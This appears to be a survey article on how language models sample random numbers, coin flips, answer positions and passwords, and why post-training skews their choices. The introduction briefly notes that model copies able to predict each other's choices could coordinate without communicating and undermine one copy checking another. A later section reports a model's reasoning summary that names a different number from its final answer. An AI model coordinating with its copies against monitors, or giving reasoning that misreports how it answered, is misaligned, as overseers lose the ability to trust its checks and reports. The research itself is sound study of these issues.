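# How well language models generate, predict and coordinate on random choices

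## How a language model makes a choice, and how randomness is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a set of probabilities that it computes from the text so far. Most questions people ask these models have better and worse answers, but some requests don't, such as picking a number from 1 to 10, flipping a coin or naming a city. Researchers use such requests to study three abilities. The first is random choice, in which each option has its intended probability and earlier choices don't help predict later ones. The second is self-prediction, which means correctly stating how one would answer a given prompt. The third is coordination, in which two copies of a model (separate running instances, each with its own conversation) settle on the same option without communicating.

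Random choice has everyday uses. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, describe a patrol program that must pick one of four servers to inspect each round. An attacker who learns its pattern will target the server it inspects least often. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, consider a program that writes exam questions and must spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D. Self-prediction and coordination matter more for oversight, because developers may use one copy of a model to check another's work, and copies that can predict each other's choices could act together without communicating.

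All three abilities depend on the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers, so it helps to see where those come from.

### From a prompt to a token

Models read and write tokens, which are chunks of text: whole words, parts of words or single characters. A model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them, according to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*. Given a prompt, the network computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, called logits, can be any numbers, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

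p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as the network computed them. A lower temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and as T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches one. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Dividing the logits by T is equivalent to raising each of the original probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one.

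The network is deterministic, as Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. The same text and parameters always give the same logits. Randomness enters only afterwards, when a sampler outside the network draws one token. Aboulalaâ compares this draw to throwing a dart at a line of length one, where the dart is equally likely to land at any point. The line is divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability, and the token whose piece the dart hits comes next. The network affects only the lengths of the pieces. The program then adds the token to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one.

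Many systems exclude the least probable tokens before choosing one at random. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, often 0.9 or 0.95. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

When an answer takes several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Gu and colleagues give the example of "move left" and "move right", which begin with the same token, so the first token doesn't determine the choice. It is therefore useful to work with the output distribution, which is the probability of each possible answer to a fixed prompt. Rewording the prompt or changing the temperature can change this distribution.

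### Base models, post-training and written reasoning

A model's output distribution changes from one stage of training to the next. A base model has learned only to predict text and treats an instruction as a passage to continue. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In Barolo's account, post-training starts with examples of instructions paired with good responses and continues with reinforcement learning, which makes the responses that people prefer more probable. Further reinforcement learning, on problems whose answers a program can check, produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

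When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the sampler draws every token of the reasoning too, and the choice may already be fixed by the end of it. Once the text contains "I'll go with 7", the model is almost certain to answer 7. The overall chance of answering 7 is then the average of its chance after each text the model might have written, weighted by the probability of that text. Gu and colleagues therefore switched the reasoning off when they wanted to read a model's probabilities for the digits 0 to 9 straight from its logits. Reading them after the reasoning would have measured a choice the model had already made.

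That kind of direct reading needs access to the network. For most commercial models, a researcher can only send the prompt many times and count the answers, and developers have been removing controls. The *Release notes* (2026) for Anthropic's Claude models list temperature, top-p and top-k among the settings that can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a programmer posted an error message showing that one of OpenAI's GPT-5 models rejected a temperature of 0.1 and accepted only the default of 1. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users cannot turn off that model's reasoning, and its replies omit the reasoning text by default. Experiments on such models measure the whole process, including the hidden reasoning, at one setting.

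### What the word "random" describes

People use "random" to describe the draw, the output distribution or a sequence of answers, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion.

A sampler draws at random whatever the probabilities are, even when the model gives the answer 7 a probability of 0.99. So if a model's answers vary from one call to the next, that shows only that the answers are being sampled.

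An output distribution is more random the more evenly it spreads probability over the options. For a request like "pick a number from 1 to 10", the usual standard is the uniform distribution, which gives each number a probability of one tenth. A random sequence must also be hard to predict from its earlier entries. A list that repeats the numbers 1 to 10 in order a hundred times contains every number equally often, but anyone who has seen the first twenty entries can predict the rest.

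### Three ways of drawing many numbers

The way a researcher collects answers determines which of these properties an experiment measures. With independent calls, the researcher sends the same prompt many times, and the model doesn't see its earlier answers. Zhao and colleagues made 1,000 such calls for each target distribution they tested, each asking for exactly one number. They treat the answers as draws from one fixed distribution, so the expected error is the constant gap between the model's distribution and the target, plus sampling noise that shrinks with the square root of the number of calls. Making four times as many calls halves the noise but doesn't change the gap.

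In batch generation, the model writes all the values in one answer. Zhao and colleagues asked for 1,000 at once. Each value depends on the ones before it, so the model can compensate for numbers it has underused, but it can also drift further from the target as the list grows. Sequential draws are an intermediate method in which the researcher asks for one value per call and includes the earlier values in the prompt.

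Dependence on earlier values tends to bring the overall frequencies closer to the target but make the order less random. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) compares the methods on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, using targets that include the integers from 0 to 99. It reports that independent calls strayed far from the target, while batches had high autocorrelation, meaning that values a fixed distance apart in the list were related. Gu and colleagues found a batch from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, that repeated itself every ten values. When they showed the model its whole history, it tended to jump away from the number it had just given, and when they showed it only the last value, it swung between low numbers and 7.

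They also looked at the first values of many separate batches, and these did not follow the target. So a balanced batch is little help to someone who needs a single number. Independent calls are the natural way to measure how copies of a model behave, because the copies, like the calls, share no memory.

### Three measures of one distribution

Suppose a model, asked for a number from 1 to 10, answers 7 with probability 0.6, 3 with probability 0.2, and 4 and 8 with probability 0.1 each. It never gives the other six numbers. (The figures are invented, though models do have favourites of this sort.)

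Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is, in bits. It is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each option and the sum runs over all options. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. The choice in the example has an entropy of about 1.57 bits, compared with 3.32 for a uniform choice among ten numbers. Since 2 to the power 1.57 is almost 3, the model's choice is about as unpredictable as a fair choice among three options.

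Someone who knows the distribution but cannot see the draw does best by always guessing the most likely number, so their success rate equals that number's probability. In this example, they would guess 7 and be right 60% of the time. If the choice were uniform over ten numbers, any guess would be right 10% of the time.

The agreement rate is the probability that two independent answers are the same. If a model answers 7 with probability 0.6, 3 with probability 0.2, and two other numbers with probability 0.1 each, two copies of it agree with probability 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42. Two copies choosing uniformly from ten numbers would agree with probability 0.10. The general formula is Σ p² for two copies of one model, and Σ pq for two models with distributions p and q. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition to study coordination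 games.

Temperature moves all three measures together. The table applies the softmax rule to the example, keeping the six unused numbers at zero.

| Distribution over 1 to 10 | Entropy (bits) | Best guess succeeds | Two copies agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example at temperature 0.5 | 0.77 | 86% | 74% |
| Example at temperature 1 | 1.57 | 60% | 42% |
| Example at temperature 2 | 1.89 | 42% | 29% |
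| Uniform | 3.32 | 10% | 10% |

In every row, the agreement rate is at most the best guesser's rate, and this holds for any distribution p. If p* is the largest probability in p, each term pq in the sum is at most p*q. The q's add up to one, so the total is at most p*. This is true for any q, including the distribution of a model's guesses about itself. A predictor that cannot see the sampler's random draw is therefore right about this model at most 60% of the time, even with full knowledge of the model.

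The same inequality applies when a model predicts its own answer. A copy of the model that guesses by answering the question again is right 42% of the time, because its guess is another random draw. A copy that always guesses the most likely answer is right 60% of the time.

The model in the example is a poor random number generator, which makes it easy to predict and makes its copies agree even when they aren't asked to. But if copies rarely agree when asked to "pick a random number", that doesn't limit how often they can agree when asked to "pick the number your copy will pick". A model with a perfectly uniform distribution for the first prompt could still answer 7 every time to the second, because the two prompts have different output distributions.

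How often two different models agree depends on whether they favour the same numbers. A second model with the same probabilities, except that those of 3 and 7 are swapped, has the same entropy and is just as easy to guess, but it agrees with the first model only 26% of the time. If either model chooses uniformly, they agree 10% of the time, whatever the other's probabilities are.

In practice, researchers have counts instead of probabilities. Ballestero and colleagues sent each question 50 times to each model and estimated the agreement rate as the fraction of pairs of answers that match. If answer r came up m_r times among N answers, the estimate is Σ m_r(m_r − 1) / [N(N − 1)]. Subtracting 1 avoids counting each answer as a match with itself, which would make the model look more repetitive than it is.

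### Testing against a target

Researchers use goodness-of-fit tests to check whether a set of answers could plausibly have come from a target distribution. For separate options, such as whole numbers, the usual test is the chi-square test. For each option, it squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then it adds up the results. If 100 answers from the example model exactly matched its probabilities, the sum would be 320. A uniform source would exceed about 21.7 only 1% of the time. For continuous values, such as decimals between 0 and 1, researchers use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. At every point, it compares the share of observed values below that point with the share expected under the target distribution, and it takes the largest difference.

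Each test gives a p-value, the probability that a source that follows the target would show a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. Zhao and colleagues count a p-value below 0.01 as a failure, while Gu and colleagues use a threshold of 0.05.

A failed test does not show how large the bias is. Suppose a model gives 7 a probability of 0.15 and shares the rest equally among the other nine numbers. If its counts match those probabilities, it passes the chi-square test at the 0.01 level with 100 answers and fails with 1,000. Yet its entropy is 3.30 bits, just below the maximum, and two copies agree 10.3% of the time. For a uniform target with n options and N answers, the chi-square sum equals N(nA − 1), where A is the agreement rate, calculated as the sum of the squared observed shares. Any fixed bias will therefore fail the test once N is large enough. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues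 also report the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the model's values would have to move to match the target.

Both tests also ignore order. The list that repeats 1 to 10 a hundred times has a chi-square sum of exactly zero, which is a perfect fit.

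## What models produce when asked for random numbers and coin flips

In one of the first tests, *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) asked ChatGPT-4 and Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The results were far from even. They also tested LLaMA, a family of open models whose probabilities they could read directly. The largest LLaMA model came fairly close to a uniform distribution, but only when the prompt already contained several example numbers. Most later studies give the model an instruction and no examples, as an ordinary user would.

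### An audit of eleven models

Zhao and colleagues ran a much larger audit, with 11 models and 15 target distributions. The three basic targets were a uniform number between 0 and 1, the bell-shaped normal distribution, and a weighted coin that gives 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. Four were somewhat harder, such as the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events happen in a fixed time. The other eight were more complex, and several of them produce occasional extreme values. Each model generated values for every target in a batch of 1,000 and in 1,000 independent calls. The temperature was 1, and the sampler excluded no tokens.

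| Model | Targets passed in a batch (of 15) | Targets passed in independent calls (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 0 |

The median model passed one in 15 targets (7%) in batches. In independent calls, ten of the 11 models passed none, and Llama 4 Scout passed only the weighted coin.

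The Wasserstein distance measures how large the errors were. For a coin, it is the gap between a model's share of 1s and the correct share. Eight of the 11 models had a gap between 0.27 and 0.32 in independent calls. Always answering 1 would give a gap of about 0.30, so most of the models seem to have almost always given the more likely outcome. For the uniform target, always answering 0.5 would give a distance of 0.25. Eight models did better, with distances from 0.15 to 0.20, and three did worse. GPT-4o's distance was 0.16 in independent calls but 0.02 in its batch.

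Zhao and colleagues conclude that models do steadily worse as the target becomes more complex. The pass counts only partly support this. Across all models, batches passed 11 of 33 tests on the basic targets, 1 of 44 on the middle group and 6 of 88 on the most complex. The average distance rises from group to group, but a target with widely spread values produces larger distances regardless of its complexity.

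They also varied the number of values from 50 to 2,000, using DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2. Batches matched the target better at first as they grew, but moved away from it beyond about 1,000 values. In independent calls, neither model reproduced the normal distribution at any sample size, and the distance from the target rose slowly as the sample grew. The number of calls cannot affect any single call, so this rise must have a different cause from the drift within a long batch. It may be due to chance or a change in the service during the experiment.

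### Favourite answers

Gu and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They made 1,024 independent calls for each of three targets: the digits 0 to 9, a decimal between 0 and 1, and the normal distribution. All 12 combinations of model and target failed the statistical test. The highest p-value was about 2 × 10⁻⁴², for Gemini 3.0 Pro on the normal distribution. For the digits, three of the four models had p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

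The answers clustered on numbers such as 7 and 42 and on the middle of the range. When the researchers switched off Qwen3-8B's reasoning and asked for a number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 every time. With reasoning on, the models described the target distribution correctly, but their answers didn't follow it. In one example, a summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning described running an internal random number generator and getting 3, but the model answered 8. Written reasoning of this kind doesn't reliably show how the model reached its answer.

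*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports how often one model gave particular answers, based on 200 calls per request. The model chose 42 in 78% of calls for a number from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% of calls for a number from 1 to 10. Its coin flips were heads 85% of the time, which gives 0.61 bits of entropy, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. When asked for a random letter, it chose G in 47% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. Five other model families each had a favourite number too (73, 47, 53, 42 and 1).

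The number a model favours depends on the prompt as well as the model. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, measured the probabilities that small Qwen3 models give to the numbers from 1 to 30. Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 79%, while Qwen3-8B split almost all of the probability between 15 (53%) and 17 (47%). When Huang and Liu raised the upper limit to 40 and sampled replies, Qwen3-4B answered 17 only 2% of the time.

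*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models gave nearly fair coin tosses when prompted in one language and heavily biased ones in another. For integers from −10 to 10, most models favoured ±3 and ±7. Four-digit PINs were the clearest exception to the general pattern. Most models came close to uniform, and Qwen-3.6 scored 0.99 on the paper's measure of randomness in both languages. Showing that all 10,000 PINs are equally likely would take a huge sample, but a favourite as strong as 42 or 7 would show up within a few dozen calls.

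The order of the options can affect a model's choice more than the options themselves. Gu and colleagues asked for a uniform choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", and the favourite was "up". When they changed the order to "up, down, left, right, fire", the favourites became "left" and "right". The third item was among the favourites both times. If an experiment uses only one order, researchers cannot tell whether a model favours a word because of the word itself or its position.

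Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. A model that answers 7 with probability 0.97 and splits the rest equally among the other nine numbers would still answer 7 about 65% of the time at temperature 2. The sampler also applies the same temperature to every other token, so the text becomes incoherent before the choice becomes fair. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 10 on Qwen3 models. The results still failed, and many answers were unusable at the highest settings. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemma 3 at four temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. In independent calls, only one of the 120 combinations of model, target and temperature passed. In batches, GPT-4o did worse at a lower temperature, losing all six of its passes at 0.5.

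### Why batches look more random

Models do better when they generate numbers in batches because the earlier values are in their context, so they can correct for numbers they have underused. Gu and colleagues found the same benefit in sequential draws, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's digits were reasonably close to uniform when each prompt listed all the previous ones.

But evening out the counts makes the order easier to predict. For example, a program that repeatedly shuffles ten cards numbered 0 to 9 and deals them all produces each digit exactly a tenth of the time. Yet anyone who has seen the first nine cards of a round knows the tenth. A digit can repeat immediately only when it ends one round and starts the next, so repeats occur in one step out of a hundred, compared with one in ten for a fair source. Digits from the same round are also negatively correlated, because dealing a high card lowers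 the average of the cards left in the deck.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's sequential draws, which tended to jump away from the previous digit, showed a similar pattern. Digits up to about ten places apart were negatively correlated. If the imaginary program stopped reshuffling, it would produce the same ten digits in the same order forever, much like the batch that repeated every ten values.

A list can be too balanced to be random. In 1,000 fair draws from ten digits, some digits come up more often than others by chance. The chi-square sum averages 9 and falls below 1 in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The usual test flags only sums that are too large, so it misses lists that are suspiciously even.

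Seeing earlier values helps models less with harder distributions. Gu and colleagues found that neither batches nor sequential draws followed the normal distribution well. When models generated a batch of normal values, the first value always fell within a narrow range. Models also often wrote the wrong number of values.

Renda and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that single draws were closer to the target than sequences. But their single draws used a temperature of 1, while their sequences used 0.8, excluded unlikely tokens and penalised repetition. They also used much smaller models, which tended to get stuck when generating long sequences. Their result is therefore weak evidence about batches from current models.

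### Coin flips compared with human sequences

Psychologists have asked people to invent random coin flips for about a century, so there is a good human standard for comparison. People usually start with heads, switch between heads and tails too often and avoid long runs. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (Van Koevering and Kleinberg, 2024) compares language models with these human results. The latest version of the paper covers only models released by 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and small Qwen models.

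Each model was first asked for one flip of a fair coin, at least 100 times. At temperature 1, both Llama models and Gemma 2 answered heads every time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered heads about 90% of the time and Qwen 81%, close to the human rate of about 80%. Llama 3 gave 660 heads in a row at temperatures from 0 to 1.

They then asked for 20 flips in one answer and cut the sequences into overlapping stretches of eight. A fair coin switches sides 3.5 times in eight flips on average. Most of the models switched about five times per stretch, even at high temperatures, which is roughly 70% of the steps, compared with 50% for a fair coin and about 60% for people. The models almost never produced three heads in a row, and their totals were closer to an even split than a fair coin's usually are.

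Some models were far more rigid than any person. Llama 3 began 638 of its 655 sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads, which a fair coin does one time in 16. After a single flip, GPT-4's estimated probability of heads was 0.001 if that flip was heads and 0.996 if it was tails.

To measure predictability, the researchers fitted a statistical model that estimates the chance of heads on the eighth flip from the previous seven, and scored it by mean squared error. For a fair coin, no method can beat 0.25, the score from always estimating 50%. The best methods get just above 0.24 on human sequences, so people are only slightly predictable. The error was well below that for most language models, though it varied widely. It was 0.149 for the smallest version of Llama 3 and 0.248 for the smallest version of Llama 3.1, whose flips were harder to predict than a person's.

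So the models are biased in the same direction as people, and usually more strongly. But they respond differently to wording. People started with heads 87% of the time when the instructions mentioned heads first, and 67% when they mentioned tails first. Qwen started with heads 47% of the time when heads was mentioned first, and 91% when tails was. Formatting also affected Llama 3, which switched between heads and tails at 65% of the steps when it wrote the letters with spaces between them, but at only 38% when it wrote them as one string.

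The subject of the request also had an effect. When asked to assign 20 patients at random to a treatment or a control group, every model switched more often than it did for coins. Llama 3.1 switched at 80% of the steps. In a real trial with assignments like these, a doctor who always expected the next patient to go to the other group would be right four times out of five, and random assignment is meant to prevent such predictions.

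Copying from training data cannot easily explain these patterns. Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched about two million documents of the kind used to train models and found fewer than 20 written-out coin-flip sequences.

### Models from the second half of 2026

All the models described so far came out in the first half of 2026 or earlier. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, plus three open models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning). Each prompt named two letters and told the model to choose one of them with a stated probability. Foster used nine probabilities between 1% and 99%, and for each one collected 120 answers from every commercial model and 480 from every open model. He varied the letters and their order so that a preference for a particular letter or position would not distort the totals.

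Without a tool that supplies random numbers, no model reliably matched the stated probabilities, even when shown its own earlier choices. Gu and colleagues got better results with uniform digits, which suggests that seeing earlier choices helps only with some tasks.

The same study includes a game like calling heads or tails. Two players each pick one of two options, and one player earns more if the picks match, the other if they differ. In the version with equal stakes, neither option is better. The prompt did not tell the models to choose at random. When playing the role that earns more for a match, the three commercial models picked whichever option the prompt listed first in 97% to 99% of replies, and Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 of its replies.

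The models' choices were almost completely predictable from the prompt. Each option's overall share still came out near 50%, as it would with fair coin flips, because Foster listed each option first in half of the prompts.

The problem persisted in new models in late 2026, but these results don't show whether the strongest models of that period had it, since Haiku and Flash are their developers' smaller, cheaper models.

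### Exam questions, image prompts and passwords

The same biases appear when randomness is only a small part of a larger task. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each, one per call, and told them to place the correct answer at random among A, B, C and D. All six failed to do so. GPT-OSS-120B put the correct answer at C in 54.6% of its questions and at A in 4.5%, so a student could get more than half of them right by always choosing C. GPT-4o put it at B in 46.8% and at D in 5.5%.

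In another test, the six models wrote prompts for an image generator, each describing a person in a coat. The instructions gave target shares for gender and ethnicity, taken from US census figures, a distribution of heights, and seven equally likely coat colours. GPT-4o described men in 75% of its prompts (the target was 49.5%), and Llama 4 Scout described women in 97%. GPT-4o described no Hispanic people (the target was 20%) and made 33.5% of its people Asian (the target was 6.5%). Llama 3.3 gave 96% of its people green coats.

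Heights varied too little in every model, with a standard deviation between 0.9 and 5.6 centimetres instead of the requested 10. Five models tested on one attribute at a time together passed only one of 20 tests, so handling four attributes at once was not the main difficulty.

Different models erred in different directions on gender and ethnicity, so the errors don't reflect one shared stereotype. But they would carry over into any image collection built from these prompts, even though its creator specified the right proportions.

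Predictability is dangerous in passwords. For *Vibe Password Generation* (February 2026), the security company Irregular sent the prompt "Please generate a password" to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in 50 separate conversations each. The passwords looked strong, with capitals, digits and symbols, but Claude's 50 answers contained only 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times. Two of Claude's conversations picked at random have about a one in eight chance of containing the same password.

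Irregular estimated the entropy of Claude's passwords by counting how often each character appeared in each position. The first character had 2.08 bits of entropy, compared with 6.13 for a fair choice among 70 characters. All 16 positions together had about 27 bits, compared with 98 for a truly random password of that length. For GPT-5.2, Irregular used the model's token probabilities as it wrote one 20-character password. This gave an estimate of about 20 bits, compared with more than 120 for a random password of that length. One character had a probability of 99.7%. An attacker could search 20 bits in roughly a million guesses, which takes a computer very little time.

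The entropy figure for Claude is, if anything, too high. It adds up the entropy at each position as if the characters were independent, although the first few characters strongly help predict the rest. Entropy also averages over all possible passwords, while an attacker would try the most likely one first. Guessing the most common password would have been correct for 36% of the 50 passwords in this test.

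Several common password checkers, including the one in the password manager KeePass, missed the weakness and rated a Claude password at around 100 bits, because they assess a password's characters and not how it was generated. Raising the temperature made little difference. At Claude's maximum setting of 1, its most common password still came up twice in ten attempts.

The good result for PINs doesn't extend to longer strings. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test that explicitly asked for random strings of 16 characters, drawn from the 95 that a standard keyboard can type. Over 1,000 strings per model, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 94 of the 95 characters, Claude Opus 4.6 used 68 and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29. All three failed the test for uniformity.

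Such passwords are already in use. Irregular searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for fragments typical of passwords from Claude and Gemini and found dozens of matches. Some coding agents also wrote such passwords into configuration files, although they could have run a proper generator. Schneier on Security's *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026) points out that the problem will grow as AI agents open accounts on their own.

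## Why the choices are skewed

A model may choose some answers more often than others because of its pretraining text, its post-training, the prompt or the sampler's settings, and several of these causes can act at once. One experiment largely rules out another possible cause, that the network's design prevents it from representing an even distribution.

In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on numbers drawn from distributions the researchers had chosen. The models were similar in design to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, but had only 6.3 million parameters. The numbers were between zero and two million and were written out in English words. The training text covered at most a tenth of that range, so the models had to generalise to numbers they had never seen.

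When the training numbers followed a uniform distribution, the models' probabilities ended up close to uniform. The KL divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical, fell from 0.228 early in training to 0.004 at the end. The models also learned a distribution that rises and falls every ten numbers, because the last word of a number shows where it is in the cycle. They failed to learn a three-number cycle, because the wording of a number doesn't show whether it is divisible by three.

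So this kind of network can represent a uniform distribution if its training text follows one. An assistant has a harder task because it gets only a description, such as "a random number from 1 to 10", and must turn that into the right probabilities.

### Number frequencies and human habits

Some numbers appear in text far more often than others, and this can distort a model's probabilities. Even after uniform training, Ranga and colleagues' models gave too much probability to numbers that often occur within longer numbers, especially "one".

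But frequency alone cannot explain why assistants favour 7 and 42. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, cites Benford's law, the observation that numbers in real-world data begin with 1 more often than with any other digit. If models simply reproduced common numbers, they would often answer 1, but in these tests they almost never did.

A better explanation is that models imitate people who are trying to pick a number at random. Coronado-Blázquez asked Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o-mini and four smaller open models for numbers in three ranges, using seven languages and six temperatures. Each combination had 100 independent calls, for a total of 75,600. Coronado-Blázquez also cites several surveys of people that allow a rough comparison, including an online one with 200,000 participants. In *The Consistency of Random Numbers*, Nelson (2013) asked one group of people for a random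 number from 1 to 100 and another for their favourite number in that range.

| Range | Common "random" choices of people | Common choices of models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 1 to 10 | 7 | 7, sometimes 5 or 8 |
| 1 to 100 | 5, 67 and 69 (Nelson); 7, 37, 73 and 77 (online survey) | 37, 42, 47 and 73 |

The models' choices match people's closely for the two small ranges and less closely for the large one. In Nelson's survey, 42 stood out among people's favourite numbers but not among their random ones. It is famous as the answer to the meaning of life in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, so models may be repeating a well-known number rather than a human habit of random choice. People's random numbers averaged 46.9, slightly below the middle of the range, while most of the models leaned towards the upper half.

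DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning looks very much like that of a person trying to seem random. In an example that Coronado-Blázquez reproduces in full, the reasoning goes through more than 30 numbers, passes over 73 as too high and 42 as possibly too clichéd, and settles on 43. However, the model's final answers often differed from the number chosen in its reasoning.

The most common choices also varied with the model and the language. For numbers from 1 to 10, DeepSeek-R1 chose 5 most often when the prompt was in Chinese, and Llama 3.1 chose 8 most often in Chinese and Russian. At temperature 2, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 in every English call, but in only 57% of French calls and 34% of Japanese ones. For numbers from 1 to 5, it usually chose 3, but in Japanese it chose 1 most often.

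Coronado-Blázquez attributes these differences to the training text in each language. That is plausible, but the study doesn't compare the models' choices with those of people who speak each language. Translating a prompt also changes its wording, and Huang and Liu found that raising the upper limit from 30 to 40 could remove a model's favourite number. The language results therefore don't show whether the differences come from a culture's number habits or from ordinary sensitivity to the prompt.

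### What post-training adds

The clearest evidence on post-training comes from comparing base models with the assistants or reasoning models made from them. Gu and colleagues asked models for a digit from 0 to 9, with reasoning switched off, and recorded the probabilities of the first token. The last column of the table shows the agreement rate calculated from their figures.

| Model | Most likely digit | Least likely digit | Two copies agree |
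|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 13.5% | 5.0% | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 66.2% | below 0.01% | 54% |
| OLMo3-7B, base | 13.6% | 5.7% | 11% |
| OLMo3-7B-Think, post-trained | 69.4% | 0.02% | 51% |

The base models' choices are slightly uneven, so two copies of the same model would match only slightly more often than if they chose uniformly at random. After post-training, two copies would match about half the time.

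West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found the same pattern with Llama 3.1. They compared the base model with four post-trained versions, at two sizes, and collected 1,500 numbers between 0 and 10 from each model. The base model already chose 7 most often, but by a modest margin. The post-trained versions were roughly ten times further from uniform on a chi-square measure, and Meta's own version answered 7 most of the time. Every 70-billion-parameter model was further from uniform than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart.

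The difference matters in games where a player needs to be unpredictable. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read their probabilities and always played the best reply to their most likely move. The larger base model lost 49% of rounds, and Meta's post-trained version lost 67%.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* examines which part of post-training is responsible, using OLMo-2, an open model with a published checkpoint for every stage. It measures error as the share of probability that would have to move to match the target distribution, averaged over five targets. The base model's error was 0.24. It rose to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, to 0.41 after training on people's preferences, and to 0.44 after a last stage of reinforcement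 learning on problems with checkable answers.

Not all further training has this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, made by training the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions more tokens of ordinary text and code, had an error of 0.17, slightly lower than the base model's 0.20. The instruction-trained version of the same base model had an error of 0.54.

The researchers also took the change that instruction training had made to Qwen2.5's weights and added different amounts of it to the base model. With the same prompt throughout, the error was 0.20 with none of the change, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125% of it. This is strong evidence that instruction training makes the skew worse, at least in models of this size (about seven billion parameters). Every base model in the study also failed on two of the five targets, so instruction training doesn't cause the whole problem.

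### Why training might favour typical answers

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the lost variety to the annotators who guide training by comparing answers and marking the better one. These annotators systematically favour familiar text. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises the finding, they tend to prefer the answer to which a base model gives a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct. Even a training signal that captured their preferences perfectly would therefore push the model towards conventional answers.

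A short calculation shows how a mild preference can produce a strong favourite. Suppose several answers are equally good, but the reward includes a bonus of α log p(x), where p(x) is the base model's probability of answer x. Preference training usually also includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. The distribution that best balances the bonus and the penalty is

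p_new(x) ∝ p(x)^(1 + α/β)

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/(1 + α/β). If a base model picks 7 with 15% probability and the other nine numbers from 1 to 10 are equally likely, the probability of 7 rises to 31% when α is twice β and to 64% when α is five times β.

Gu and colleagues' OLMo3 figures show that post-training did more than sharpen the base model's distribution. Sharpening alone would exaggerate the base model's favourites without changing their order. The digits 3, 4, 5 and 7 do have the highest probabilities both before and after post-training, but their order changes. The base model's favourite, 4, falls from 13.6% to 4.4%, while 3 rises from 13.2% to 69.4%.

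Preference training also can't be the only cause. OLMo-2 became more skewed during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Mistral-7B's error rose from 0.20 in the base model to 0.45 after instruction training, for which its developer mentions only supervised fine-tuning.

However, supervised fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that the effect depends on the model and the data, and that fine-tuning can bring a model closer to the target variety whether it starts with too little or too much. So the training examples probably matter more than the method. Data that show only one good answer per question don't teach a model to spread its probability over many equally good ones.

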